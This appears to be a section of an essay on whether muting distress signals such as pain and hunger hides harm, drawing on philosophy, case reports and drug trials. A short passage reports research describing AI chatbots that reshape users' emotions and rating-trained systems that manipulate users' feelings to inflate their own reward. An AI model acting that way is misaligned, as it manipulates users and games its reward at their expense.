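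People may refuse Nozick's experience machine because they dislike giving up the life they have, so their refusal may be weaker evidence that they value reality than he thought. De Brigard (2025), in *REALITY DOESN'T MATTER*, describes an inverted version in which you learn that your present life is already a simulation and can unplug. If people cared mainly about reality, they should be eager to leave, but many are not. De Brigard attributes the reluctance in both cases partly to status quo bias and risk aversion.

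In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers agrees that status quo bias best explains why most people refuse Nozick's experience machine. His surveys changed Nozick's question in steps. Removing irrelevant details raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points, asking people to choose for a stranger added another 12, and neutralising the status quo added a further 12. The last step accounts for less than a third of the shift, although choosing for a stranger probably also reduces the influence of people's own present lives.

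In the inverted case, someone may instead refuse to unplug because she doesn't want to lose her friends, which is a preference about people rather than a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith doubted that any survey could settle the question, because respondents can't put themselves in the state of mind of a person who actually faces the choice.

If status quo bias is strong, Nozick's experience machine is a weaker argument against hedonism, but a decline is also harder to detect. People who would refuse to enter the machine might also refuse to leave it once inside. Similarly, a population that had slowly come to rely on relief could prefer to keep it just because they already had it.

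Hedonists hold that people who stay content for their whole lives are doing well, so to them "contentment without welfare" is close to a contradiction. They can still object to muting when it leads to less pleasure or more pain in the long run. The man who sleeps soundly while his tooth decays is an example, because the abscess will hurt later and an infection could shorten a life he enjoys. Hedonists also would not count the pedal-pressing rat as well off if it only wanted the stimulation and did not like it. But they reject the idea that a contented person has lost something merely because her contentment no longer matches her circumstances. If she loses political influence or friendships and never misses them, the disagreement over whether she is worse off is about values, and better monitoring would not resolve it.

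### Adaptive preferences

Nozick's machine is imaginary, but real people are often content in bad circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them. Elster focused on cases where people's desires change in this way without their noticing, which he distinguished from deliberately deciding to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might.

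The economist Amartya Sen used the same phenomenon to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction or fulfilled desire. People who have been deprived for a long time, he argued, may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems possible, so a measure of their satisfaction would overstate their welfare. In one of his examples, a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, widows were much less likely than widowers to say that their health was poor, though Sen saw no reason to think they were healthier.

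In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen, described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. At first they showed no anger about this, since they knew no other way of living. After a government programme gave them information and a chance to meet, they began to demand better services.

These cases count against the strongest form of the detection objection, because the harm was bodily and people still did not protest. But they don't show that the feelings had faded. A woman who has been ill for years may feel as bad as anyone but regard it as normal, and so tell an interviewer that her health is fine. This kind of adaptation leaves the distress signal intact but changes how the person interprets it. It is also easier to reverse than a loss of feeling, as the women in Andhra Pradesh showed, because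 new information can turn a familiar discomfort into a grievance. If a drug has removed the discomfort, the person has less to reinterpret.

### Feelings that AI has shaped

In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) describe a harm they call affective self-alienation, in which long interaction with an AI system gradually separates a person's emotional responses from her own history of valuing things. They call it structurally analogous to adaptive preference, citing Elster and Nussbaum. In standard cases of adaptive preference, the change comes through beliefs, options or social pressure, whereas the AI system acts on feelings directly.

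They think the harm has two parts that reinforce each other. The person's desires change, and because emotions steer attention, what she notices changes too. Suppose a man used to feel a pang when a week went by without a call from his brother. After a year of evenings with a chatbot, he no longer feels it. He has lost some contact with his brother and also the feeling that would have made him notice, and his new calm feels like his own.

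This is close to muting, and it creates the same problem for anyone who relies on self-reports. Ifländer and colleagues define affective harm so that it counts "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". That definition allows for real cases, but it makes the claim hard to test. Marriage, therapy and grief all change what people feel and notice, and the paper gives no clear way to tell alienation from ordinary growth. The studies it cites, on matters such as flattery, emotional dependence and self-harm, make the mechanism more plausible, but a test would have to follow the same people's feelings over months and compare them with those of similar people who did not use the system.

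The paper also discusses harm to third parties, which suggests one way to notice the problem. The brother hasn't spent his evenings with the chatbot, so he may still miss the calls and ring to ask what has happened.

### When someone else controls the signal

The rat presses its own pedal, and Ring and Orseau's agents program their own boxes. People who take a painkiller for a headache are in much the same position, but a seller, an institution or an AI system can also act on someone else's feelings, which changes the incentives. A wirehead that needs to stay alive has a reason to look after itself, whereas a company that sells relief may lose nothing when a customer's condition gets worse, as long as the customer keeps paying.

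Everitt and colleagues mention a related suspicion, which they attribute to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. If so, the user is part of the algorithm's reward process, and soothing or exciting her tampers with that process. A model trained on user ratings could have a similar incentive to change how users feel. The system would then be the one wireheading, and the user would gain only whatever comfort came with it.

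The other difference gives more reason for hope. People, unlike the rat at the pedal, can enjoy a source of comfort and still conclude that it is bad for them. They can also act before the comfort takes effect, by booking the dentist before they take a painkiller or asking a friend to check on them in a month. Ring and Orseau's agents have no standard apart from the quantity they maximise, so they have no basis for objecting.

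However, reflection depends on knowing that something may be wrong. A man with a muted toothache can reason that he should see a dentist because he knows about the decay. If Ifländer and colleagues are right, a person whose feelings have changed slowly may never think to reflect, since nothing feels wrong. She would need an outside prompt, which a seller who profits from her calm has no reason to provide.

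## People who cannot feel pain, and trials of whether pain relief hides disease

A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. Most of those whom doctors have described come to far more harm than other people, which suggests that muting pain is not generally safe. The condition has several genetic causes. Some mutations keep pain-sensing nerve cells from developing, while others affect a channel those cells need to send signals, as *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* explains.

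### Injuries that nobody felt

In *The Gift Nobody Wants*, Brand and Yancey (1993) describe Tanya, a girl whom the surgeon Paul Brand examined at a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana. As a toddler she had bitten off the tip of a finger and painted with the blood. At four she had infected ulcers on both feet and a dislocated ankle, and she looked faintly bored while Brand probed down to the bone.

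Her mother inspected Tanya's feet every evening and often found a new wound. These inspections did part of the job of pain, since they caught most injuries within a day. But Tanya went on walking on her damaged feet, tore off her bandages and refused to wear proper shoes. By the age of eleven she had lost both legs and most of her fingers. Pain would have made her aware of the wounds, as the inspections did, but it would also have made her stop walking on them.

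Other reports describe similar injuries. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* covers five people. Three had bitten off the tip of their tongue in childhood, and three had broken limbs. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a report on three young Bedouin sisters, lists burns, lost toes and bone infections. The girls could feel a light touch or a pinprick, but a hard squeeze of the Achilles tendon did not bother them. Their family or doctors noticed one girl's broken shoulder from the swelling and another's broken shin from her limp.

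The damage builds up with age. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a Chinese man who repeatedly broke bones without pain from the age of ten. By his thirties, those fractures and many smaller injuries had left several joints swollen, unstable and deformed. His older brother, who had similar symptoms, died in an accident, though it isn't clear whether insensitivity to pain contributed.

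It is harder to say how much the condition shortens life. *Identification of founder and novel mutations that cause congenital insensitivity to pain* attributes deaths to injuries and illnesses that patients could not detect. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024) write in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* that careful medical attention can lengthen patients' lives, as one would expect if late detection causes much of the danger.

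Some of the harm to people who cannot feel pain has other causes. One form of the condition also stops people sweating, so they overheat, and the missing nerve fibres disturb how their bones grow and heal, according to *Silent Suffering*. The Bedouin sisters are better evidence about pain itself because they sweated normally. Published cases probably also exaggerate the danger, since a child who bites through her tongue will reach a specialist sooner than one who has only a few odd scars.

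### Leprosy, diabetes and feet

Leprosy and diabetes can make people who grew up feeling pain lose the ability to feel it, which is closer to what a drug does. Doctors once widely assumed that leprosy made flesh rot. Paul Brand spent years studying the hands and feet of patients in India and found that the patients were injuring themselves without knowing it. He concluded that "painlessness was the most destructive aspect of the disease", in the words of *Dr Paul Brand* (2023), a profile from CMC Vellore, the hospital where he did the work.

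In New Guinea, Brand watched an old man reach into hot coals to fetch a yam that a woman had dropped. The man had only blistered stubs for fingers. He must have known that fire burns. People who know about a danger can probably avoid it for the few weeks a broken ankle takes to heal, but doing so for a lifetime, through every small chore, is evidently much harder.

Some of the protection happens without people noticing. Brand's team recorded the pressure under people's feet with ink-filled socks. Over an eight-mile run, a healthy runner shifted the load around his foot so that no patch of skin took too much. Leprosy patients, on shorter runs, left virtually the same print at the end as at the start, because they kept landing on the same spots. The healthy runner would not have mentioned this in a survey about pain, because he was never conscious of the signals that changed his stride.

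But even a little feeling can help prevent injury. One of Brand's leprosy patients, Pedro, had a single sensitive spot on his left palm, about the size of a nickel. He used the spot to test the heat of a coffee cup before picking it up, and kept that hand free of damage for fifteen years. Most people who take a painkiller keep far more feeling than Pedro had, so the worst injuries in this literature are a poor guide to what ordinary pain relief will do.

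Diabetes damages the longest nerves first, so the toes usually go numb before the hands. When Brand told a group of diabetes specialists that loss of pain caused most of their patients' foot ulcers, the chairman objected that diabetics heal badly because of poor circulation. Brand replied that in his own clinic, ulcers appeared in the same places on diabetic and leprous feet, heat measurements suggested that most of the diabetic feet had enough blood to heal, and many long-standing ulcers closed within six weeks in a plaster cast. He accepted that a minority of diabetics had too little blood supply.

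One of the sceptics, John Davidson, ran a large diabetes clinic in Atlanta. He hired a foot specialist and made every patient take off their shoes and socks at each visit. He then discovered that 150 of his patients had had amputations in the previous year, most of which he hadn't known about. The patients hadn't mentioned their ulcers during visits because the ulcers didn't hurt. According to Brand and Yancey, the inspections soon cut the amputation rate in half.

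The result is impressive for such a cheap monitor, but it comes from Brand's own account, and there was no comparison clinic. Surgeons had been quick to amputate once they saw diabetes on a patient's chart, so some of the improvement may have come from better treatment of ulcers they would have found anyway. The story is still more hopeful than Tanya's, because most of Davidson's patients would accept treatment for a sore once somebody pointed it out.

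### Brand's artificial alarms

Brand's team at Carville also tried to build a substitute for pain. They put pressure sensors in gloves and shoes and connected them to a signal that went off when the load became dangerous. By Brand's later account, the first versions used sounds and lights. Patients noticed the signal, but if they were in the middle of something, they carried on.

The team then switched to an electric shock, delivered to a part of the body that could still feel. The shock was unpleasant enough to get a response, but a patient who wanted to do something that would set it off could turn the equipment off, finish the job and turn it back on. The sensors were also expensive and fragile, and Brand eventually gave up. He came to think that an alarm had to hurt and be beyond the patient's control.

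Better electronics would solve only part of this. Engineers working on artificial limbs can now measure pressure where the limb meets the skin, but *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* notes that existing systems rarely give pain-related feedback comparable to human sensation. Even if the sensor were perfect, patients could still switch it off. Davidson's inspections avoided that problem because a staff member carried them out, so they did not depend on the patient wanting to stop at that moment.

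### Silent heart attacks

People can also have a heart attack without knowing it. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, a joint standard from the main cardiology societies, estimates that systematic MRI scans would find an unrecognised heart attack in about one in five people over 70, though most of the damaged areas would be small.

Muted pain is only one reason for this. Many of these people remember symptoms when a doctor asks, but at the time they did not think the symptoms were serious, or they sought help and the doctor missed the diagnosis. They may have felt chest pain and treated it as ordinary, like Sen's widows, who rarely described their health as poor.

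*Cardiovascular Imaging for Coronary Artery Disease in Patients with Diabetes Mellitus* reports that MRI found unrecognised heart attacks in almost 20% of people with diabetes who had no symptoms. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a much cheaper test that records the heart's electrical activity, found them in 5%. Taken at face value, these figures mean the ECG detected about one case in four. A clinic that relied on ECGs would badly underestimate how many of its patients had had an unrecognised heart attack.

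Detecting a silent heart attack in time can matter a lot. *A silent myocardial infarction in the diabetes outpatient clinic* describes a man whose heart attack was found only because he happened to have a routine ECG at his clinic that day. Otherwise he would have gone about his normal activities without the drugs that reduce deaths after a heart attack, and at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm with no hospital staff nearby.

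Silent heart attacks also predict later deaths. *Silent Myocardial Ischemia* cites combined results from two cohorts in which people with a silent heart attack later died suddenly from heart disease at 2.65 times the rate of people without one. For recognised attacks the figure was 3.99. Silent attacks are mostly small, and a person has to survive one for it to be found later, so the lower figure isn't evidence that silence protects people. To measure the harm from masking pain, researchers would need to compare similar attacks with and without it.

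In another cohort, adding silent heart attacks to a standard formula for predicting heart disease made only a modest difference, which could have been due to chance. The formula already uses factors such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, so the absence of chest pain may matter fairly little when doctors decide who needs long-term treatment. But those factors don't help in the first hours of an attack, when only pain or an ECG would reveal it.

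### A woman who felt little pain or fear

The best counterexample to Tanya is a woman who had thumb surgery at a hospital in Inverness at 66. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, report that this operation is normally very painful afterwards. She took some paracetamol on the day and wanted nothing more, even after the nerve block had worn off.

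She was missing a stretch of DNA in a previously unknown gene, which the researchers named *FAAH-OUT*. She also carried a common variant of the neighbouring gene *FAAH*. *FAAH* makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body produces that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of the comparison group. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* later found changes in the activity of other genes that might also contribute to her lack of pain and anxiety.

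She was fit, active and optimistic, and she scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Chilli peppers that most people find very painful gave her a pleasant glow in the mouth.

Her condition had drawbacks. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed she had hurt herself, and she had scars on her arms and hands. She forgot words in the middle of sentences. When surgeons replaced her hip the year before, the joint was in a far worse state than she could have guessed, because it had never hurt.

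She may have fared so much better than the children in the other reports partly because her insensitivity was incomplete. Tests showed a reduced response to painful heat, and she once rated her pain at one out of ten after the hip operation. Her wounds also healed unusually fast, which would have made each injury less serious regardless of how much pain she felt.

She came to doctors' attention only at 66, because she had needed little help until then. Somebody with the same mutations who died in a house fire at 30 would have left no case report. Her case shows that a person can live a long and cheerful life with very little pain, but not how often people like her do.

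Like the man who took painkillers for his toothache, she felt fine while the damage got worse. But it isn't clear that knowing about it would have helped her much. Doctors cannot reverse osteoarthritis, and they could replace the joint when she lost the use of it. Years of pain might have done little more than get her an earlier operation.

### Morphine before a diagnosis

A doctor who examines a painful abdomen presses on it and asks where it hurts. Tenderness low on the right suggests appendicitis, and a rigid abdomen can mean that something has burst. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons therefore worried that morphine would remove the evidence they needed to make a diagnosis.

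The British surgeon Zachary Cope gave the best-known version of the rule in his textbook on the acute abdomen (sudden abdominal illness that may need surgery). He thought it might look cruel but was "really kind to withhold morphine" until the doctor knew whether to operate. Agodirin, Oguntola and colleagues (2013) quote him in *Preoperative pain treatment in acute abdomen in Osogbo, Nigeria* and point out that the reluctance dates from a time when doctors gave morphine in doses large enough to sedate people. Doctors kept following the rule after they stopped giving such large doses. In Nigeria, nearly half of surgical patients still received no prescription for pain relief before their operation.

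Payne and Neupane (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Opioid Analgesia in Acute Abdominal Presentations*, reviewed 16 randomised trials of pain relief for such patients. Eight of them compared an opioid with a placebo. In five of those, by Pace and Burke and by teams under Thomas, Gallagher, Güngör and Oğuztürk, the researchers worked out how often doctors reached the right diagnosis:

| Trial | Patients | Opioid | Correct with opioid | Correct with placebo |
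|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Pace and Burke, 1996 | 71 | morphine | 80% | 61% |
| Thomas, 2003 | 74 | morphine | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| Gallagher, 2006 | 153 | morphine | 86% | 85% |
| Güngör, 2012 | 80 | morphine | 80% | 78% |
| Oğuztürk, 2012 | 210 | tramadol | 96% | 94% |

Oğuztürk's trial also had a paracetamol group, where doctors were right 94% of the time. The percentages are not comparable across trials because the researchers defined accuracy differently and recruited different patients. Within each trial, though, there is no sign of the large loss of accuracy one would expect from Cope's rule.

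Pain relief changed what doctors found when they examined people. In a trial by LoVecchio, tenderness shifted or faded after morphine but not after placebo, and Güngör found more changes in rigidity with morphine. Payne and Neupane argue that tenderness ought to fade when pain does, and that doctors should worry about wrong diagnoses and late operations rather than these changes.

The Nigerian trial shows how pain relief can help diagnosis. The same doctor examined each of 95 patients before an injection of tramadol or water and again 15 to 20 minutes after it. The diagnosis changed in 10 of the 46 patients who got tramadol, compared with 2 of the 49 who got water. Eight of the ten changes were improvements. Once patients stopped flinching, the doctor could find the sore place more precisely. One patient who seemed to have appendicitis turned out to have an ovarian cyst and avoided an unnecessary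 operation.

The other two changes made the diagnosis less accurate. In one patient the doctor had correctly suspected a perforated appendix, then downgraded it to ordinary appendicitis after the tramadol, which is the kind of mistake Cope feared. Agodirin and colleagues conclude that pain relief "will not mask clinical signs", which is too strong given this patient, even if the drug did more good than harm overall. The doctor had also examined everyone before they received anything, so the trial can't show how well he would have diagnosed them if he had first examined them after pain relief.

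### Why similar results do not prove equivalence

Thomas's trial found almost the same diagnostic accuracy in both groups, but with only 74 patients, it could not rule out a large difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.73 to 1.27 times the accuracy with placebo. Accuracy with placebo was 66.7%, so accuracy with morphine could have been anywhere from about 49% to 85%, or roughly one correct diagnosis fewer or more for every six patients.

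Gallagher's trial was larger and had a narrower confidence interval, ranging from diagnostic accuracy 11 percentage points worse with morphine to 12 points better. The trial therefore does not rule out 11 extra wrong diagnoses in every hundred patients, which would be a serious problem.

To show that morphine is safe in this sense, researchers would first have to decide how much accuracy they would be willing to lose. They would then need a trial big enough to exclude any loss greater than that. If doctors are right in a share p of cases with either treatment, and the largest acceptable loss is d, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

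n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the drug safe to 2.5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of success if there is no true difference. With p at 85% and a tolerable loss of 5 points, n is about 800 per group, or 1,600 patients in total. Gallagher analysed 153 patients, and Agodirin and colleagues planned their trial to detect a jump in accuracy from 60% to 85%, so it was too small to rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

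Several small trials that agree are more reassuring than any one of them alone. Payne and Neupane did not pool the trials because they differed too much, and they conclude that whether opioids affect diagnostic accuracy across all kinds of abdominal illness is still unknown. They nevertheless advise doctors not to delay pain relief routinely. That advice seems right, because withholding morphine leaves people in pain and none of these trials found the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

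The trials also tested only partial pain relief, so doctors could still find tenderness when they pressed. In Gallagher's trial, morphine lowered pain by a median of 33 points on a 100-point scale within 15 minutes. Only 3 of the 46 Nigerian patients given tramadol said they had no pain afterwards.

### Nerve blocks and compartment syndrome

A nerve block can remove pain much more thoroughly. An anaesthetist injects local anaesthetic next to a nerve, and the limb beyond it may go numb for hours. Doctors still argue about whether a block can hide a worsening condition, particularly in patients who have broken a leg.

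The muscles of the lower leg sit in compartments wrapped in tissue that hardly stretches. After a fracture, swelling can raise the pressure inside a compartment until blood no longer reaches the muscle, which may then die within hours. Surgeons treat this condition, called compartment syndrome, by cutting open the tissue around the compartment. The usual early warning is pain that seems far too severe for the injury and gets worse when someone stretches the muscle.

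Some surgeons therefore oppose nerve blocks for patients at high risk. Many anaesthetists reply that the evidence is mostly reports on single patients, and that some of these patients complained of severe pain despite the block but staff just gave them more painkillers. They also argue that a weaker dose can dull the pain of a fracture without hiding the pain of a dying muscle, in which case the main danger is that staff don't take new pain seriously.

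This would be hard to settle with a trial because compartment syndrome is uncommon. If it affected 2% of the patients in a trial of 1,000 people, each group would contain about ten cases, and one or two more late diagnoses with the block could easily be due to chance. But someone can lose a leg because of a single missed case, so doctors may reasonably disagree about what to do in the meantime.

Hospital staff can measure the pressure directly by putting a needle or a thin tube into the muscle. This measurement doesn't depend on the patient feeling anything, but staff have to take readings often enough, including overnight. The readings can also raise false alarms, which lead to unnecessary operations.

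### In hospital and at home

A scan can likewise give a doctor some of the information that abdominal tenderness would. Payne and Neupane suggest that CT and ultrasound have made doctors less dependent on subtle findings from a physical examination. The trials are therefore a fair guide for modern hospitals, but a weaker one for places without scanners.

Some tests meant to replace pain as a warning still depend on the patient feeling it, though, so pain relief can make them fail too. In one check for an inflamed gallbladder, the examiner presses with the ultrasound probe and asks whether that is where it hurts. In a trial by Noble with 30 patients, an opioid or placebo changed the emergency doctors' result only once. But nine of the radiologists' examinations were inconclusive on this sign, and the radiologists attributed three of those to the pain medication.

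Everyone in these trials had also already gone to hospital. By the time they got the drug, their pain had brought them to a doctor who was looking for the cause and could examine them again an hour later. Agodirin and colleagues even excluded people who had taken painkillers earlier in the illness. A man who takes a strong painkiller at home, feels better and goes to bed never enters such a trial, so its results don't include his missed appendicitis.

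The effects after people leave hospital are also less certain. Payne and Neupane mention an observational study in which patients with abdominal pain were more likely to return within 30 days if they had received an opioid before discharge than if they had received paracetamol or an anti-inflammatory drug. The opioid may have hidden disease, but it is at least as likely that doctors gave opioids to sicker patients and that the researchers' adjustments did not fully account for this.

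The hospital evidence therefore supports giving pain relief while somebody looks for the cause. It applies much less to a person alone at home, who may have no scan, no doctor and nobody to notice that he looks worse than yesterday. Most people are in that position for most of their lives, so it is the more relevant case for a slow decline across a whole society.

In 1953 Brand lay alone in a cheap New York hostel for six days with a high fever, living on orange juice, milk and aspirin. He felt terrible and knew he ought to call a doctor, but his room had no telephone and he was too weak to go downstairs. A colleague who had thought Brand looked unwell heard that he had missed an appointment, and rang the hotels in the phone book until he found him.

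## Drugs that suppress appetite

When someone who weighs 100 kg and has a full fridge feels hungry, their body is rarely short of food. Drugs that dull hunger are therefore a good test of whether muting a feeling can improve health, and their trials have included far more people than the morphine trials did.

The best-known of these drugs are the GLP-1 receptor agonists, such as semaglutide, sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss. GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. The body breaks it down quickly, but the drugs act on the same receptors for much longer. Half of a dose of semaglutide is still in the body after a week, so people inject it weekly.

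### Hunger, nausea and the stomach

Natural GLP-1 has little effect on body weight. Beutler (2026) explains in *GLP-1 physiology and pharmacology along the gut-brain axis* that mice bred without the GLP-1 receptor eat a normal amount of ordinary food and weigh about the same as other mice. This suggests that the drugs, which activate the receptor far more than a meal would, don't work by replacing a missing fullness signal.

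The weight loss depends on the drugs acting in the brain. When researchers removed the receptor from the brain cells of obese mice, two of the drugs, liraglutide and dulaglutide, no longer made the animals lose weight. Much of the effect seems to come from the dorsal vagal complex, a region in the brainstem that receives signals from the gut. Part of it lacks the usual barrier between blood and brain, so drugs in the blood can reach it. The drugs also indirectly reduce the activity of a group of cells in the hypothalamus that make mice hungry.

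The area postrema, part of the dorsal vagal complex, detects toxins and can trigger vomiting. *A single dorsal vagal complex circuit mediates the aversive and anorectic responses* reports that, in mice, cells there were responsible for both the weight loss and the nausea-like aversion. Cells in a neighbouring area restrained ordinary eating but did not contribute to the drug's effect. If the same is true in people, the drugs may put them off food as much as they reduce hunger. But Beutler cites liraglutide experiments that found nearly the opposite. Removing the receptor from the neighbouring area weakened the long-term weight loss, while damaging the area postrema did not.

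The drugs also slow the stomach, which is often given as a reason people on them feel full. Friedman, Harmsen and Camilleri (2026), in *Appetite Suppression by GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists*, tested this with data from 136 adults with obesity who had taken liraglutide or a placebo for 16 weeks. The participants ate a slightly radioactive egg meal, which a scanner tracked as it left the stomach, and in a separate test ate as much as they liked from a buffet. How fast someone's stomach emptied explained only 4–6% of the variation in how much they ate or could drink. Among people taking liraglutide, some had stomachs that stayed slow, some had stomachs that slowed and then recovered, and some had stomachs that never slowed, but all three groups ate about the same amount. These groups had only 16 to 24 people each, though, and liraglutide is weaker than the newer drugs.

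People on these drugs still feel some hunger. In the trials reviewed by Rutigliani, Cross and colleagues (2026) in *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists and Weight Loss*, ratings of appetite fell by roughly 0–20%, while the amount people ate when free to choose fell by up to about 35%. The effect on appetite can fade. In one study, people on dulaglutide reported 55% less appetite after a month, against 12% less in the control group, but after three months their appetite was back where it started. In a small brain-imaging study summarised in *Examining the Omission of Dietary Quality Data*, people on liraglutide responded less to pictures of food after ten days than people on insulin did, but the difference had gone by 12 weeks.

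Many users say the drugs reduce "food noise", or constant, intrusive thoughts about food. Rutigliani and colleagues found no study that had measured this directly, so appetite ratings may not capture everything that changes.

### Better health with less hunger

*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (Wilding, Batterham and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of STEP 1, the main weight-loss trial of semaglutide. The trial enrolled 1,961 adults without diabetes who had a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 30, or at least 27 with a related health problem. Everyone got help with diet and exercise, and two-thirds also got semaglutide, while the rest got a placebo. After 68 weeks, the semaglutide group had lost 14.9% of their weight on average, and the placebo group 2.4%. Half of the people on the drug lost at least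 15%. The semaglutide group also reported a larger improvement in physical functioning. Nausea was common but usually mild, and the weight stayed off after it passed, which suggests that nausea was not the only reason people ate less.

Losing weight is not the same as becoming healthier, so the SELECT trial tested whether semaglutide reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. *Semaglutide and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Obesity without Diabetes* (Lincoff, Brown‑Frandsen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the trial randomly assigned 17,604 people to weekly semaglutide or a placebo. They were aged 45 or over and had cardiovascular disease, a BMI of at least 27 and no diabetes. Over an average of 40 months, 6.5% of the semaglutide group had one of these events, compared with 8.0% of the placebo group. The rate was 20% lower with the drug (95% confidence interval,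 10% to 28% lower), which meant one fewer person having such an event for about every 67 treated.

Deaths from any cause were also 19% less frequent, but this result is less certain. The researchers had planned to test the outcomes in a fixed order and stop at the first that missed statistical significance. Cardiovascular death, the first secondary outcome, narrowly missed it, so they did not formally test deaths from any cause.

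The rate of serious adverse events of every kind may be the most useful figure for judging hidden harm. Lincoff and colleagues recorded such events in 33.4% of people on semaglutide and 36.4% of people on placebo. About twice as many people stopped taking semaglutide as stopped taking placebo because of side effects, mostly stomach and bowel trouble. But if weaker hunger had been hiding a common and dangerous condition, three years of follow-up in thousands of people should have shown at least a hint of it.

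The SELECT trial is the clearest evidence that weakening a distress signal can coincide with better health. Its participants had plenty of stored energy, so their hunger mostly did not reflect a need for food.

The trial can't show, however, that reduced hunger protected their hearts. In *Semaglutide and cardiovascular outcomes by baseline and changes in adiposity measurements*, Deanfield, Lincoff and colleagues (2025) found that the weight people had lost on the drug by week 20 did not predict their later risk. A reduction in waist size did predict it, but accounted for only about 33% of the benefit. The drug may also act on inflammation or blood vessels, in which case it would have provided some of the benefit even without reducing hunger. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, paid for both trials, employed some of the researchers and would benefit from a finding that the drug helps people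 who lose little weight. The findings therefore need independent confirmation, though the main result is large and came from a blinded trial.

Deanfield and colleagues also found that people in the placebo group who lost weight had a higher risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. The most likely explanation is that illness makes people lose weight, which is why doctors treat unexplained weight loss as a warning. A patient on semaglutide is expected to eat less and lose weight, so if a tumour takes away her appetite, she and her doctor may take it as a sign that the drug is working well. The drug could mask the disease without muting any feeling the disease causes, because the symptoms would look like the drug's intended effects.

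### Harms the trials could have missed

People who lose a lot of weight, by whatever method, lose some muscle as well as fat. Deanfield and colleagues point out that body weight does not distinguish the two, so a bathroom scale would show the same success whichever was lost. Losing some muscle may matter little to a heavy man of 50, because he also has much less weight to carry, but an 80-year-old who can barely get out of a chair has less muscle to spare.

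The trials also provide little evidence about vitamin and mineral deficiencies. *Hidden Malnutrition in the GLP-1 Era* notes that most of the main trials were not designed to study nutrition and rarely tested people's blood for deficiencies. The remaining evidence comes from medical records, food diaries and reports on individual patients, which can't show how common a deficiency is.

The largest set of records covers 461,382 adults in the United States who started a GLP-1 drug between 2017 and 2021 and had no earlier diagnosis of a nutritional deficiency. *Micronutrient Deficiencies in the Era of Second-Generation Incretin-Based Therapies for Obesity* reports that 12.7% had a recorded deficiency or a complication of one within six months, and 22.4% within a year. Most of these cases were vitamin D deficiency, which 13.6% of users had after a year. By then, 3.2% had iron-deficiency anaemia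 and 0.1% had thiamine deficiency, which can damage the brain.

These numbers probably overstate the drugs' effect. *Nutritional Care for Adults With Obesity* reports that about 80% of the patients had type 2 diabetes and that most were also taking metformin, a diabetes drug that can cause vitamin B12 deficiency. The records did not include what patients ate. People who start a new drug also see doctors more often, and blood tests ordered at those visits can find deficiencies that existed before they took the drug.

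Food diaries provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. Johnson, Milstead and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating nutrient intake during use of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonist*, asked 69 users to record what they ate for three days. Their average vitamin D intake was 4 micrograms a day, against a recommended 15, and they also consumed too little fibre and calcium. But the study had no record of their diets before they started the drug, and many people who have never taken it also eat badly. All the researchers worked for GNC, a company that sells supplements.

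Still, these drugs could plausibly cause nutritional deficiencies. Someone who eats a third less of the same food also gets a third less iron from it, and will not feel the shortage directly. Hunger is a poor detector of a missing vitamin, but it makes people eat more of everything. Blood tests are the right way to monitor for deficiencies when hunger is suppressed, and *Lean Mass and Musculoskeletal Preservation in GLP-1-Based Obesity Treatment* recommends a low threshold for ordering them.

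### People outside the trials

Rutigliani and colleagues report that about 12% of the US population had used a GLP-1 drug by May 2024, and that about 40% of those users said they took it to lose weight. The share of people who have used one is probably higher now. Annual US spending on the drugs rose from $13.7 billion in 2018 to $71.7 billion in 2023. So a treatment that weakens a basic feeling can reach a large part of a population within a few years, mostly because people want it.

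The appetite suppression often doesn't last, though. Between 20% and more than 50% of patients stop taking the drugs, depending on the study, and they often regain the weight. Their appetite evidently returns, along with any warning it gives.

As these drugs become more widely used, they reach people unlike those in the trials. *First study with positive cardiovascular outcome in obesity* stresses that 38% of the patients in SELECT were 65 or over, and that the benefit looked similar in people over 75. But the age tables in Deanfield and colleagues' paper list only 48 patients aged 85 or over, out of 17,604. Because everyone had a BMI of at least 27, the trial included no thin old people. A thin woman of 88 who skips lunch because she isn't hungry can lose little weight before she becomes weak, so for her, hunger is much more likely to be a sign that she needs food.

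STEP 1 and SELECT didn't study underweight people either, because their entry rules excluded them. The drugs would probably suppress their appetite too. Rutigliani and colleagues cite an experiment in which 20 healthy men of normal weight felt less hungry and more full after an infusion of GLP-1. An underweight person who buys semaglutide online may therefore get the appetite loss she wants, but without the spare fat that made it safe for the people in SELECT.

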